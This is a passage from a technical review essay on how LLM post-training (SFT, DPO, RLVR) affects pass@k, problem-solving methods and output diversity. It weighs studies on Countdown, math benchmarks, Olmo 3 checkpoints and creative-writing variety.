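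Dang and colleagues reported a larger recovery of this kind, this time after SFT. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 math examples for ten epochs (passes through the data). Pass@1 kept rising, but for larger *k*, pass@*k* peaked early and then fell. They averaged the weights of a late checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@*k* and also had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint. Raising the temperature never brought pass@*k* to the same level.

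Their explanation is that pass@*k* depends on both a model's average accuracy and how evenly its successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@4 scores are 94% and 50%. Fine-tuning moved the models toward the second pattern. Raising the temperature spread successes more evenly but lowered average accuracy, while averaging the weights improved both.

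One of their measurements does concern the final weights. At the last SFT checkpoint, eight ordinary samples from Qwen-2.5-0.5B included the right answer 73.7% of the time, and the best alternative sampling rule reached 74.4%. The model's eight most probable *distinct* answers included it 87.8% of the time. Picking those eight requires a good estimate of the model's answer probabilities, but not knowing which answer is right. So the final model often ranked the right answer highly on problems where ordinary sampling missed it and repeated other answers. This doesn't show that fine-tuning suppressed the right answers, however, since the model might have ranked them just as highly before.

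### Longer problems and a pipeline that keeps its variety

A Countdown solution has only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation left after the start. An ordinary math solution may have hundreds, so it has many more chances to go wrong after a good start.

Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a solution as a stand-in for how the solution starts, and compared Qwen2.5-7B with an RLVR-trained version. On GSM8K, they found 224 first calculations that the base model used and the RLVR model never reached in 64 samples. One of them began a solution that worked backward through a problem about baking cookies. When given one of these calculations, the RLVR model reached the right answer 85.0% of the time, and for 155 such calculations on MATH500, it did so 71.3% of the time. But pass@64 over six math benchmarks was about the same before and after RLVR (75.4% and 76.0%), so the model could already solve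 most of these problems in another way. The result shows that the RLVR model can continue from a start it no longer uses, but not that it can regain the ability to solve a problem it had lost.

Finishing a solution became more of a bottleneck as the remaining work grew. The researchers supplied partial solutions to 534 four-number Countdown problems, stopping at four different depths. The step-275 model's advantage over the step-50 model shrank when more calculation was left. A model given only the start of a long proof or program may therefore fail to reach a solution that it could still produce with more help.

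RLVR also doesn't always make a model's openings less varied. In the Olmo 3 7B models, pass@1 rose from 44.7% after SFT to 50.8% after DPO and 61.3% after RLVR. The entropy of the first calculation, which is higher when openings are more varied, was 1.19, 1.27 and 1.14 nats after the same three stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR applied directly to the base model lowered this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74 nats.

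The Olmo 3 comparison starts after SFT, so it would miss any earlier losses. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in the answers of Olmo 3's "Think" models had already reached its lowest level before reinforcement learning began. They estimated that the base model's answers to a prompt contained about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for the final models. RLVR may have preserved variety in these models partly because little remained by then.

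Training on varied examples before RLVR doesn't guarantee protection either. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to four solver-written solutions per Countdown problem, reaching 70.9% coverage. When they continued with GRPO, the randomness of the model's responses fell very low. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports a similar failure on a different task. After fine-tuning on varied solutions, ordinary GRPO still lowered pass@128 to 68.5%, about the same as GRPO without that fine-tuning. Replaying the varied solutions throughout reinforcement learning kept it at 74.8%.

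### A test with the final weights alone

To determine whether a solution is suppressed or erased, researchers would have to measure how much help the model needs to produce it again, using only the final weights. They would also have to give an earlier checkpoint the same help for comparison.

The Countdown study comes close. Naming one of 16 starts takes 4 bits. Compressing the start with the model's own predictions, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do with prompts, would take more bits because the final model assigns it a low probability. By the figures above, encoding an abandoned start this way would take about 12 more bits at step 275 than at step 25. But only the shortest program counts, so the 4-bit description is the better measure.

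The remaining weakness is that a solver chose each hint for its problem. A fixed rule that tries every number with every operator and divides the samples equally among these starts would avoid this. The rule takes a few lines of code and contains no information about any solution. For a problem with four numbers, 2,048 samples, the same number that failed on the 33 lost problems, would allow 128 attempts from each of the 16 starts. If the step-275 model solved the lost problems under this rule, suppression would be the clear explanation. If it failed and the step-50 model succeeded, the case for erasure would be much stronger.

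Some abilities may come back only with further fine-tuning, which could also teach them again. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from such training:

excess description length = bits to encode the training answers as the model learns − *n* × bits per new answer after training

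The first term adds up the model's prediction error on each of the *n* training answers, measured just before the model trains on that answer. Suppose this sum is 150 bits for 100 answers, and the trained model needs 0.5 bits to encode each new answer. The excess is 150 − (100 × 0.5) = 100 bits, which is the amount of generally useful information the model absorbed. If the training answers are random, the expected excess is zero, because learning them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

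The number of bits depends on the training method and can include bits used to learn the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A small total doesn't prove the model already had the ability, because one well-chosen example can rule out many wrong rules at once. To check, researchers could run the same fine-tuning on the post-trained model and on a similar model that never had the ability. If both absorbed about the same number of bits to reach the same score, the fine-tuning probably taught the ability again. If the post-trained model needed far fewer, much of the ability was probably still in its weights.

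## Whether only rare behaviors are removed

People often reconcile the losses with the hypothesis by arguing that post-training removes only behaviors the base model rarely produced. On this view, solving a problem once in 200 attempts hardly counts as an ability, and post-training leaves the model's real abilities intact. If so, the claim that post-training preserves the base model's capabilities is almost true.

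The view predicts that behaviors the base model rarely produced are likely to disappear, while those it produced often almost never do. Evidence about the problems a model can solve mostly fits this prediction, but evidence about the methods it uses does not.

### How a rare solution can go unrewarded

Ideal reweighting would make every correct answer more likely, however rare, so defenders of the view must explain why rare ones become less likely. Todd Zhou points out that training uses small samples in practice. If a model solves a problem with probability *w* per attempt, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is (1 − *w*)^8.

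| Success rate *w* | Chance of no correct answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, so those failures don't directly reinforce wrong answers. But the weights keep changing as the model trains on other problems, and those changes tend to make its output less random. If this drift makes a rare solution much rarer before it appears in a group, training may never reward it.

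When a rare solution is sampled, it is strongly reinforced. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 in a group that is half successes. The outcome therefore depends on whether the first success comes before the drift has gone too far. Suppose a problem comes up once per epoch and *w* is 0.01. If *w* stays the same, the chance of seeing no success is 67% after five epochs (40 attempts) and 20% after 20 epochs (160 attempts). In a long run, most such solutions would be rewarded at least once unless the drift was fast. Zhou did not measure how fast it was.

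Zhou's simplified model assumes that training makes a language model always right on problems whose initial success rate is above a threshold and always wrong on problems below it. If the threshold fell between the two problems in the earlier benchmark, which start at 0.30 and 0.01, pass@1 would rise from 15.5% to 50% and pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when training does not lower success on any problem that the base model often solved.

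Zhou assumes that the threshold describes where training ends up, but does not derive it from GRPO. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a threshold, but in a toy setting and for a different reason. In that setting, RLVR favors the correct step throughout training if the base model picks it often enough, and disfavors it otherwise. Faulty reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer is also rewarded, and can displace the correct reasoning.

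### Boundary prompts

Zhou calls a problem a *boundary prompt* if the base model solves it on fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. That is a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. To test whether the losses occur on these problems, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH three times and tested the resulting models on 3,000 held-out problems. Zhou used one batch of base-model samples to group the problems and another to measure pass@256, so that a single lucky success could not count twice.

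On average, the trained models stopped solving 654 boundary prompts, and pass@256 on that group fell by 39 points. Zhou then replaced the GRPO update with a KL penalty that kept the model close to the base model on any problem the base model failed in all eight samples. With this change, the number of lost boundary prompts fell to 91, and pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test set was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO.

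This supports the mechanism, because the change protects the kind of problem that the mechanism puts at risk. But some of the benefit may come from training less. In single runs, protecting a random 70% of the training problems reduced the boundary loss from 39 points to 24, and stopping at step 300 instead of step 1,000 reduced it to 16 at the same pass@1.

The size of the loss is doubtful. The paper reports 654 lost boundary prompts but only 201 lost problems for "all" prompts, which is impossible unless the two figures come from different sets of problems. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems would also lower pass@256 by about 22 points unless gains on other problems offset it, yet pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test set fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%.

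Pass@256 can also mislead about where the losses fall, because it is much more sensitive to changes in rare successes than in common ones. If training cut every success rate to a fiftieth, a problem at 30% would drop to 0.6%, and its pass@256 would go from nearly 100% to 79%. A problem at 1% would drop to 0.02%, and its pass@256 would go from 92% to 5%. The losses would seem to fall mostly on rare successes even though training had cut both rates by the same factor. Pass@1 rose in Zhou's runs, so training didn't cut every success rate this way, but it could have greatly lowered success rates on some commonly solved problems with little effect on pass@256.

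### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 math problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

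They call this *overtraining*, meaning continued training on a problem after it can no longer improve the score of interest. For pass@256, that point comes very early. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of 1/8, and at that rate the chance of 256 straight failures is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still changes the weights that all problems share. During the run, the share of training problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

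When the researchers trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Their method penalized each wrong answer directly, so problems with eight failures still changed the weights, which they would not do in GRPO. These results fit Zhou's suggestion that training on other problems makes rare solutions less likely.

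The team also tracked individual problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. By epoch 20, the model had stopped solving 152 of the 711 and had started solving 38 of the 265. The table shows how many attempts succeeded before training for the 152 problems, and after training for the 38.

| Successes in 256 attempts | Problems that left | Problems that entered |
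|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 152 | 38 |
| At least 2 | 91 | 17 |
| At least 5 | 32 | 3 |

Some of these changes are due to luck. If a problem's success rate stays the same and two batches of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. Five successes would all fall in the first batch only about 3% of the time. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were four times as many losses.

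These counts are good evidence that training removes only rare behaviors. Of the 152 lost problems, 120 had at most four successes before training, which is an observed rate of 1.6% or less. The other 32 had an observed rate of about 2% or more, which is still consistent with fairly rare successes.

The problems that entered the solvable set don't necessarily reflect new abilities. Half of the 265 entered at one or more of the six checkpoints tested, but most dropped out again. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared successful derivations from reinforcement-learning models with failed ones from their base models. In a random sample of 50 pairs, a human reader confirmed ten steps that only the trained model's derivation contained, but nine of the ten appeared elsewhere in the base model's samples. Ten steps is a small number, but this overlap suggests that many apparent gains were also rare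 behaviors before training.

To work out how the risk of loss depends on the starting success rate, we also need to know how many problems at each rate the model could still solve after training. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing this in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an already post-trained model for images and text, and sorted 700 problems by its starting accuracy over 64 attempts. The model initially solved 292 of these problems sometimes but no more than half of the time, and after GRPO it had completely forgotten 11.0% of them. This result is still hard to interpret, because the group covers such a wide range of starting success rates and 64 attempts are so few. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 1% would show no successes in 64 attempts more than half of the time.

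Later in training, Qin and colleagues also retested problems that the model had recently got right on every attempt. In 21% of 1,275 such checks, the model now got some attempts wrong. This seems to count against the view, but it could happen without any forgetting, because a problem with a constant success rate of 97% would produce at least one failure in eight attempts about 22% of the time.

A more controlled comparison started from a single checkpoint and returned the same mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay. During the delay, the model training without these problems usually solved fewer of them on all 16 attempts than the model training with them. Performance on well-learned problems may therefore drift too, although the second model's extra practice could also explain the gap. Any such drift would be a small loss of reliability on problems that the model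 still solves.

### A common method that disappeared

A problem can remain solvable while one way of solving it disappears, and pass@*k* doesn't measure this loss. The cookie problem from Zhou and Li is an example. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year.

One way to solve the problem is to work backward from the end: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and 100 / 2 = 50. Another is to let *x* be last year's number and solve 2*x* + 15 − 5 = 110. Qwen2.5-7B got the right answer in 59 of 64 samples, and in 10 of those it worked backward. An RLVR-trained version never worked backward in 64 samples and used the equation in 53.

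With zero in 64, the 95% upper bound on the method's rate is about 4.6%, so the method may not be gone entirely. The base model had used it about 16% of the time. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance that all ten backward solutions would come from the base model would be about 1 in 1,500. So training removed, or nearly removed, a method that few people would call rare in the base model.

Zhou's mechanism does not explain this loss well. At a rate of 16%, a group of eight attempts has about a 74% chance of containing at least one backward solution, so training on similar problems would have had many chances to reward one. The self-reinforcing process described earlier explains the loss better. In that process, training strengthens each way of starting a solution in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so the model can lose even a common method if it uses another more often.

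Zhou and Li picked this example to illustrate their point, so on its own it is weak evidence of how often such losses happen. The abandoned first calculations described earlier come from a broader count of up to two of the base model's most frequent first calculations for each problem. The RLVR model had abandoned 224 of 384 on GSM8K and 155 of 337 on MATH500. Those figures probably overstate the loss of common methods, because a problem's second most frequent first calculation may be uncommon. Switching from arithmetic to algebra can also change the first calculation even if the reasoning is much the same.

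The count is cleaner for Countdown because a program can identify every way of starting. Of the starts that the model used at least 5% of the time at step 50, 28 had vanished by step 275 and 24 were still above 5%. The 95% upper bound on the final rate for each of the 28 is about 0.9%, so each probably became at least five times less common.

Not every pipeline loses such methods. The Olmo 3 model solved the cookie problem backward in 1 of 64 samples after SFT, 8 after DPO and 6 after RLVR.

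A defender could reply that the RLVR-trained Qwen model still solves the cookie problem, so it hasn't lost any competence that matters. That is reasonable, but it replaces the original claim that training removes only rare behaviors with the claim that training may remove common ones as long as the model can still get the answer some other way.

### Were the rare successes ever competence?

If many of the rare successes were lucky guesses, losing them would mean very little loss of capability. This is a serious possibility on some benchmarks. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one, and 256 would have about a 23% chance.

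Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A sample counts as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning in each solution several times.

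They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@*k* and sometimes overtook it, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. The trained model stayed ahead on the stricter score for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. They also read many of the base model's solutions and found that it often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

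Wen and colleagues also explain how RLVR could improve reasoning when the checker grades only the answer. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and one attempt in five is sound. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average and faulty ones earn 0.16 less, so GRPO tends to reinforce sound reasoning. Part of the fall in pass@*k* could then come from the model making fewer lucky guesses, which would be an improvement. The argument depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often than faulty reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not always the case.

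The main weakness of the stricter score is its judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the original judge and others by planting errors in the reasoning, and the judges accepted the damaged reasoning almost as often as the undamaged reasoning. Their verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and the original judge also passed most wrong answers. The stricter score differed from ordinary pass@*k* for a Qwen2.5 base model like the one in the original study, but it added almost nothing for current models.

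The result on AIME may still be informative, because a lucky guess often doesn't follow from the reasoning before it, and the judges seem able to notice that. Their acceptance of a solution doesn't show that it was sound, though. The base model does get some answers right by luck, but nobody knows how much of the loss at large *k* these answers explain.

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the loss. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's solutions to hard GSM8K problems by hand and found a valid one for nearly every problem. In Countdown, the answer is the whole calculation, so a wrong calculation can't give a right answer. A model can still find a valid expression by chance, but the step-50 model completed the 28 starts it later abandoned far more often than blind guessing would.

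Those completion rates suggest a better test of competence than the overall success rate. A model might solve a problem 1% of the time because it picks the right approach once in 90 attempts and then carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Or it might take the same poor approach every time and succeed by chance once in 100 attempts. Both models have the same pass@*k*, but only the first has a skill that post-training could remove.

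A broader objection is that at very large *k*, successes stop reflecting anything the model has learned. Since no answer has a probability of exactly zero, even a model that can barely add would produce a correct proof of a hard theorem given enough attempts. The model would have to depart from every procedure it had learned to produce that proof, so the proof wouldn't show an ability.

This is a good reason to ignore astronomically large values of *k*, but it doesn't apply to the experiments discussed here. A model that picked ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would have less than a 1 in 10⁵¹ chance of producing a particular ten-token string. A model that writes out a valid solution once in 256 attempts, or even once in 8,192, must be using something it has learned. Only a short final answer is easy enough to hit by chance, and the lucky-answer objection already covers that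 case.

### Plotting losses against base probability

Researchers could settle most of this by plotting how much the success rate on each problem changed during training against its rate in the base model. They should measure the change as a ratio of the two rates, because counting solved and unsolved problems exaggerates the losses among rare successes. They would also need to sort the problems using one batch of base-model samples and measure the change using a fresh batch. Otherwise, a problem that seemed easier because of a few lucky successes would appear to get worse even if its true success rate hadn't changed.

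Successes should also count only if their reasoning is correct. Automated judges aren't yet reliable enough to check this, so the best tasks are those in which a program can check every step, such as Countdown or proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. For ordinary math problems, people would have to read a random sample of solutions at each success rate.

If training removes only rare behaviors, the ratio should stay near or above 1 for everything the base model did fairly often, and fall below 1 only for rare behaviors. The counts from the overtraining study suggest that a plot with one point for each problem would look roughly like this. A second plot should have one point for each *method* of solving a problem. The cookie problem and the abandoned Countdown starts suggest that in this plot the ratio would fall far below 1 even for some methods that the base model used 5% to 15% of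 the time. The same kind of plot could test whether rare facts are lost first.

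## Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

A model that loses one way of solving a math problem can often still reach the answer. But requests for advice, stories or opinions have many good answers, so a narrower range may be worse for the user. If the lost answers were mostly wrong or irrelevant, diversity collapse is a by-product of removing bad answers, and the selection claim easily explains it. If good answers were lost too, post-training must be selecting for something besides quality, or damaging the model.

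### Several answers in one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) defend the quality-control account in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that aligned models drop unhelpful content and combine the useful points from several base-model answers into one longer answer.

They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, its post-trained version. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing three sample exchanges written by people. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers used 434 short questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA collection, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They left out LIMA's prompts about coding, rewriting and summarizing.

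The similarity score for two answers is the number of distinct word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0, when they share no stems, to 1, when their sets of stems are identical.

| Model | Disputed questions: similarity | Words per answer | Open-ended questions: similarity | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base with sample exchanges | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
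| Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's answers were much longer than the base model's and much more alike. The researchers had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the information in a base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. When the chat answer left something out, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to disputed questions by the side they took. Most base answers said yes or no, while most chat answers presented both sides. So some of the variety that had been spread across different base answers now appeared within each chat answer.

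This is decent evidence for questions that ask for information or advice, but GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of whole answers. Five rambling answers with one good suggestion each would all score badly, so losing all five suggestions would look like filtering out bad answers. Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement either, as the question about the ark shows. The account also depends on being able to combine answers. One can add a suggestion to a list, but nobody can merge five short stories into one that keeps what each offered.

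### Prompting a base model to answer like a chat model

In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model could write the chat model's answers without further training. They tried a series of prompts on Llama 2 and Mistral base models, drew five answers each time, and kept the one most similar to an answer from the matching post-trained model. Prompts with sample answers written by the post-trained model produced closer matches than prompts with answers written by people, and choosing samples to suit the question brought the matches closer still.

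The best prompt added a summary of the post-trained model's answer to the question. With it, the Llama 2 base model's closest answer scored 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. Two answers from the chat model scored 0.34 and 0.36 on average. The researchers conclude that current methods "capture but do not extend" the useful part of what the base model does, and count this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

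The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the summary gave the base model much of the content and the comparison sets the best of five base answers against an average pair of chat answers. It still shows that the base model could write like the chat model when given the content, which supports the selection claim for style and structure. It can't show that the chat model kept the base model's other good answers. Testing that would require the reverse experiment, prompting the chat model to write those answers.

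### Where the Olmo 3 models lose variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control account on a wider range of tasks, including code and stories. Their 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, consist of one base model and three lines of post-training that start from it:

- *Think* models learn from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then go through DPO and RLVR.
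- *Instruct* models start from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. They train on about 2.2 million further examples from more sources, without written reasoning, and then go through DPO and RLVR too.
- *RL-Zero* models, of which there are six, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, math, factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested values. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt, for 500 prompts in most tasks, and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Their main measure turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs. A score of zero means all 16 answers have the same meaning.

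The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety occurred while it was imitating two teachers. The Instruct line lost less in SFT and more in DPO, and ended with about the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since both lines use the same sequence of methods. That is plausible, but the Instruct line also started from a model whose variety had already collapsed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

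RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed the base model less. Its models got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

On story prompts, a score for varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only vocabulary and phrasing would therefore suggest that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

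The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering was reducing variety. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. On most tasks, variety barely changed. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.051 to 0.052, compared with 0.172 for the base model, and accuracy fell by 18 points. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights and that suppressing the reasoning never restores it.

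Their own figures for summaries contradict "never". On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. But the summaries also got worse. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, had preferred the Think model's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time, and that fell to 12.5%. Much of the restored variety may therefore consist of bad summaries, which gives some support to the quality-control account.

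### Wrong answers and narrower right ones

To separate quality control from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks in which a program can check the answers. They measured variety twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones, for problems with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that quality control can't explain is then

share = (fall in variety among correct answers) / (fall in variety among all answers)

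On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, variety among all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. The second drop is about 10% of the first (0.032 / 0.318), so most of the lost variety was among incorrect programs.

The table compares the shares stated in the paper with those calculated by applying the formula to the paper's scores for the final Think and Instruct models. The last row uses only the Instruct model.

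| Task | Stated share | Share at the final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 83% | 91–95% |
| GSM8K, MATH-Algebra, MATH-Geometry | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% | about 10% |

The MBPP row matters because it changes whether most of the loss on that task came from removing wrong answers. In all six Think and Instruct checkpoints, at least 54% of the loss was among correct answers. The figure for the final Instruct model is 62%, which leaves exactly 38% for the removal of wrong answers, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. A separate measure, which compares the structure of correct programs and scores 1 when two programs have no structure in common, also shows a loss of variety among correct answers. On MBPP the score fell sharply, from 0.927 in the base model to 0.590 in the final Think model.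 On HumanEval it fell only from 0.590 to 0.531.

The results at the two extremes, HumanEval and IFEval, need some caution. The base model solved just 14% of the 164 HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, so its score for correct answers comes from about 23 problems at most, probably the easiest, while the trained models' scores cover far more. On IFEval, an answer is "correct" if it obeys checkable instructions, such as a required format, even if it is irrelevant or badly written. Some of the narrowing that the formula measures among correct IFEval answers is probably the result of training removing these bad answers.

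Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the quality-control account and the view of collapse as harmful are each partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. The corrected figures shift the balance somewhat. In five of the six tasks, most of the lost variety was among answers that passed the check.

The researchers' evidence that the lost variety was useful comes from majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 final answers. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4% but added only 0.4 points for the final Think model. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, and voting helped the RL-Zero model twice as much. These gains show that varied mistakes are useful, because voting helps most when wrong answers differ from one another. They are little evidence about the value of varied correct answers,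 because a vote counts only final answers, and two correct solutions by different methods help no more than two identical ones.

### Stories and contested values

The quality-control account is weakest for creative writing. On the story task, the base model's 16 responses to a prompt contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, the most of any task. For the final Think and Instruct models, the figure was 2.6. The judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so quality control certainly explains part of the loss. But higher average quality doesn't show that all the lost kinds of story were bad. The RL-Zero models kept all of the variety and won only about half of their comparisons, as one would expect if nothing in their training rewarded good fiction.

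On PRISM, a set of prompts on contested values, variety fell by a similar amount, from the equivalent of 4.6 distinct answers to 1.6 in both lines. Lake and colleagues can reply that answers that each set out several views will resemble one another, and the distance measure can't distinguish them from the answers of a model with only one opinion. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared. In a test for contradictions between answers, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more than they conflicted. The contradictions could reflect real differences of view or plain inconsistency.

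Developers can try to protect variety during training. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, for instance, changes the DPO objective to give more weight to good responses that differ from others to the same prompt. But *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, argues that researchers have judged such methods by surface measures, such as vocabulary and distances between embeddings. It examines stories' openings and emotional arcs instead, and finds that variety in both collapsed even under training designed to preserve it. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data implicitly favor certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

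There is independent support for preferences of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who rate responses favor those the base model finds more likely, even between equally correct ones. The reweighting formula for ideal selection shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that the reward for a response *y* is its quality *r*(*y*) plus a small bonus for being typical, α log π₀(*y*). Then

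π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

If the base model writes one of two equally good plots three times as often as the other, the ratio stays at three to one with no bonus. If α is four times β, the ratio becomes 3⁵, or 243 to one, and the rarer plot almost disappears from the model's output, although nobody thought it was worse.

Changes to training can reduce the collapse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that a modified form of SFT closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model, without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that, after further pretraining on creative writing, directly rewarding variety in genre, style, tone and names increased it. Those four attributes don't include openings or emotional arcs, so the workshop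 paper's objection may apply here too.

### Lost ability or changed habit

The model may have lost the ability to write the missing kinds of story, or post-training may have only suppressed them, which would be closer to a changed habit.

Several findings suggest that the loss of variety reflects a change in habit rather than ability, at least for short answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list every answer to simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o covered 94% of them when it could give up to 1,000, so a post-trained model can produce variety when asked. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models settle on one answer when asked to draw at random from a distribution, and that the problem gets worse at every stage of post-training. The same models still describe the distribution correctly when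 asked, so they have kept the range of answers but become worse at sampling from it. Random sampling is itself a skill, so a model can lose an ability here even if it keeps every answer.

The chat format is partly responsible for the loss of variety. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's make output less varied, even at high temperature. Removing them generally raised variety in the same models. The Olmo 3 experiment used an empty reasoning block, which didn't test the effect of these markers, so the experiment can't establish that all of the collapse is independent of format.

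There is also evidence that the loss of variety is more than a change in the model's default behavior. In Countdown, where training had removed many alternative solutions, asking for a different method barely helped. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) describes prompting for variety as sensitive to wording and context. Listing national parks is also much easier than writing 16 good stories with different emotional arcs, so results from the first task may not carry over to the second.

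If the model can still give the missing answers but rarely does, the selection claim and the preservation claim can both still hold. If it can no longer give them, the preservation claim is false for those answers, and the selection claim is an incomplete account of post-training, which would also have damaged the model's ability to give answers it didn't select.

Either way, these results count against the narrow reading that post-training selects only formats, because a story's plot and the side taken in a dispute are content.

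### The missing test

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether prompting or light retraining can restore varied *correct* answers in the model that lost them, using only that model's weights and outputs. Several studies come close, but they also use outside resources.

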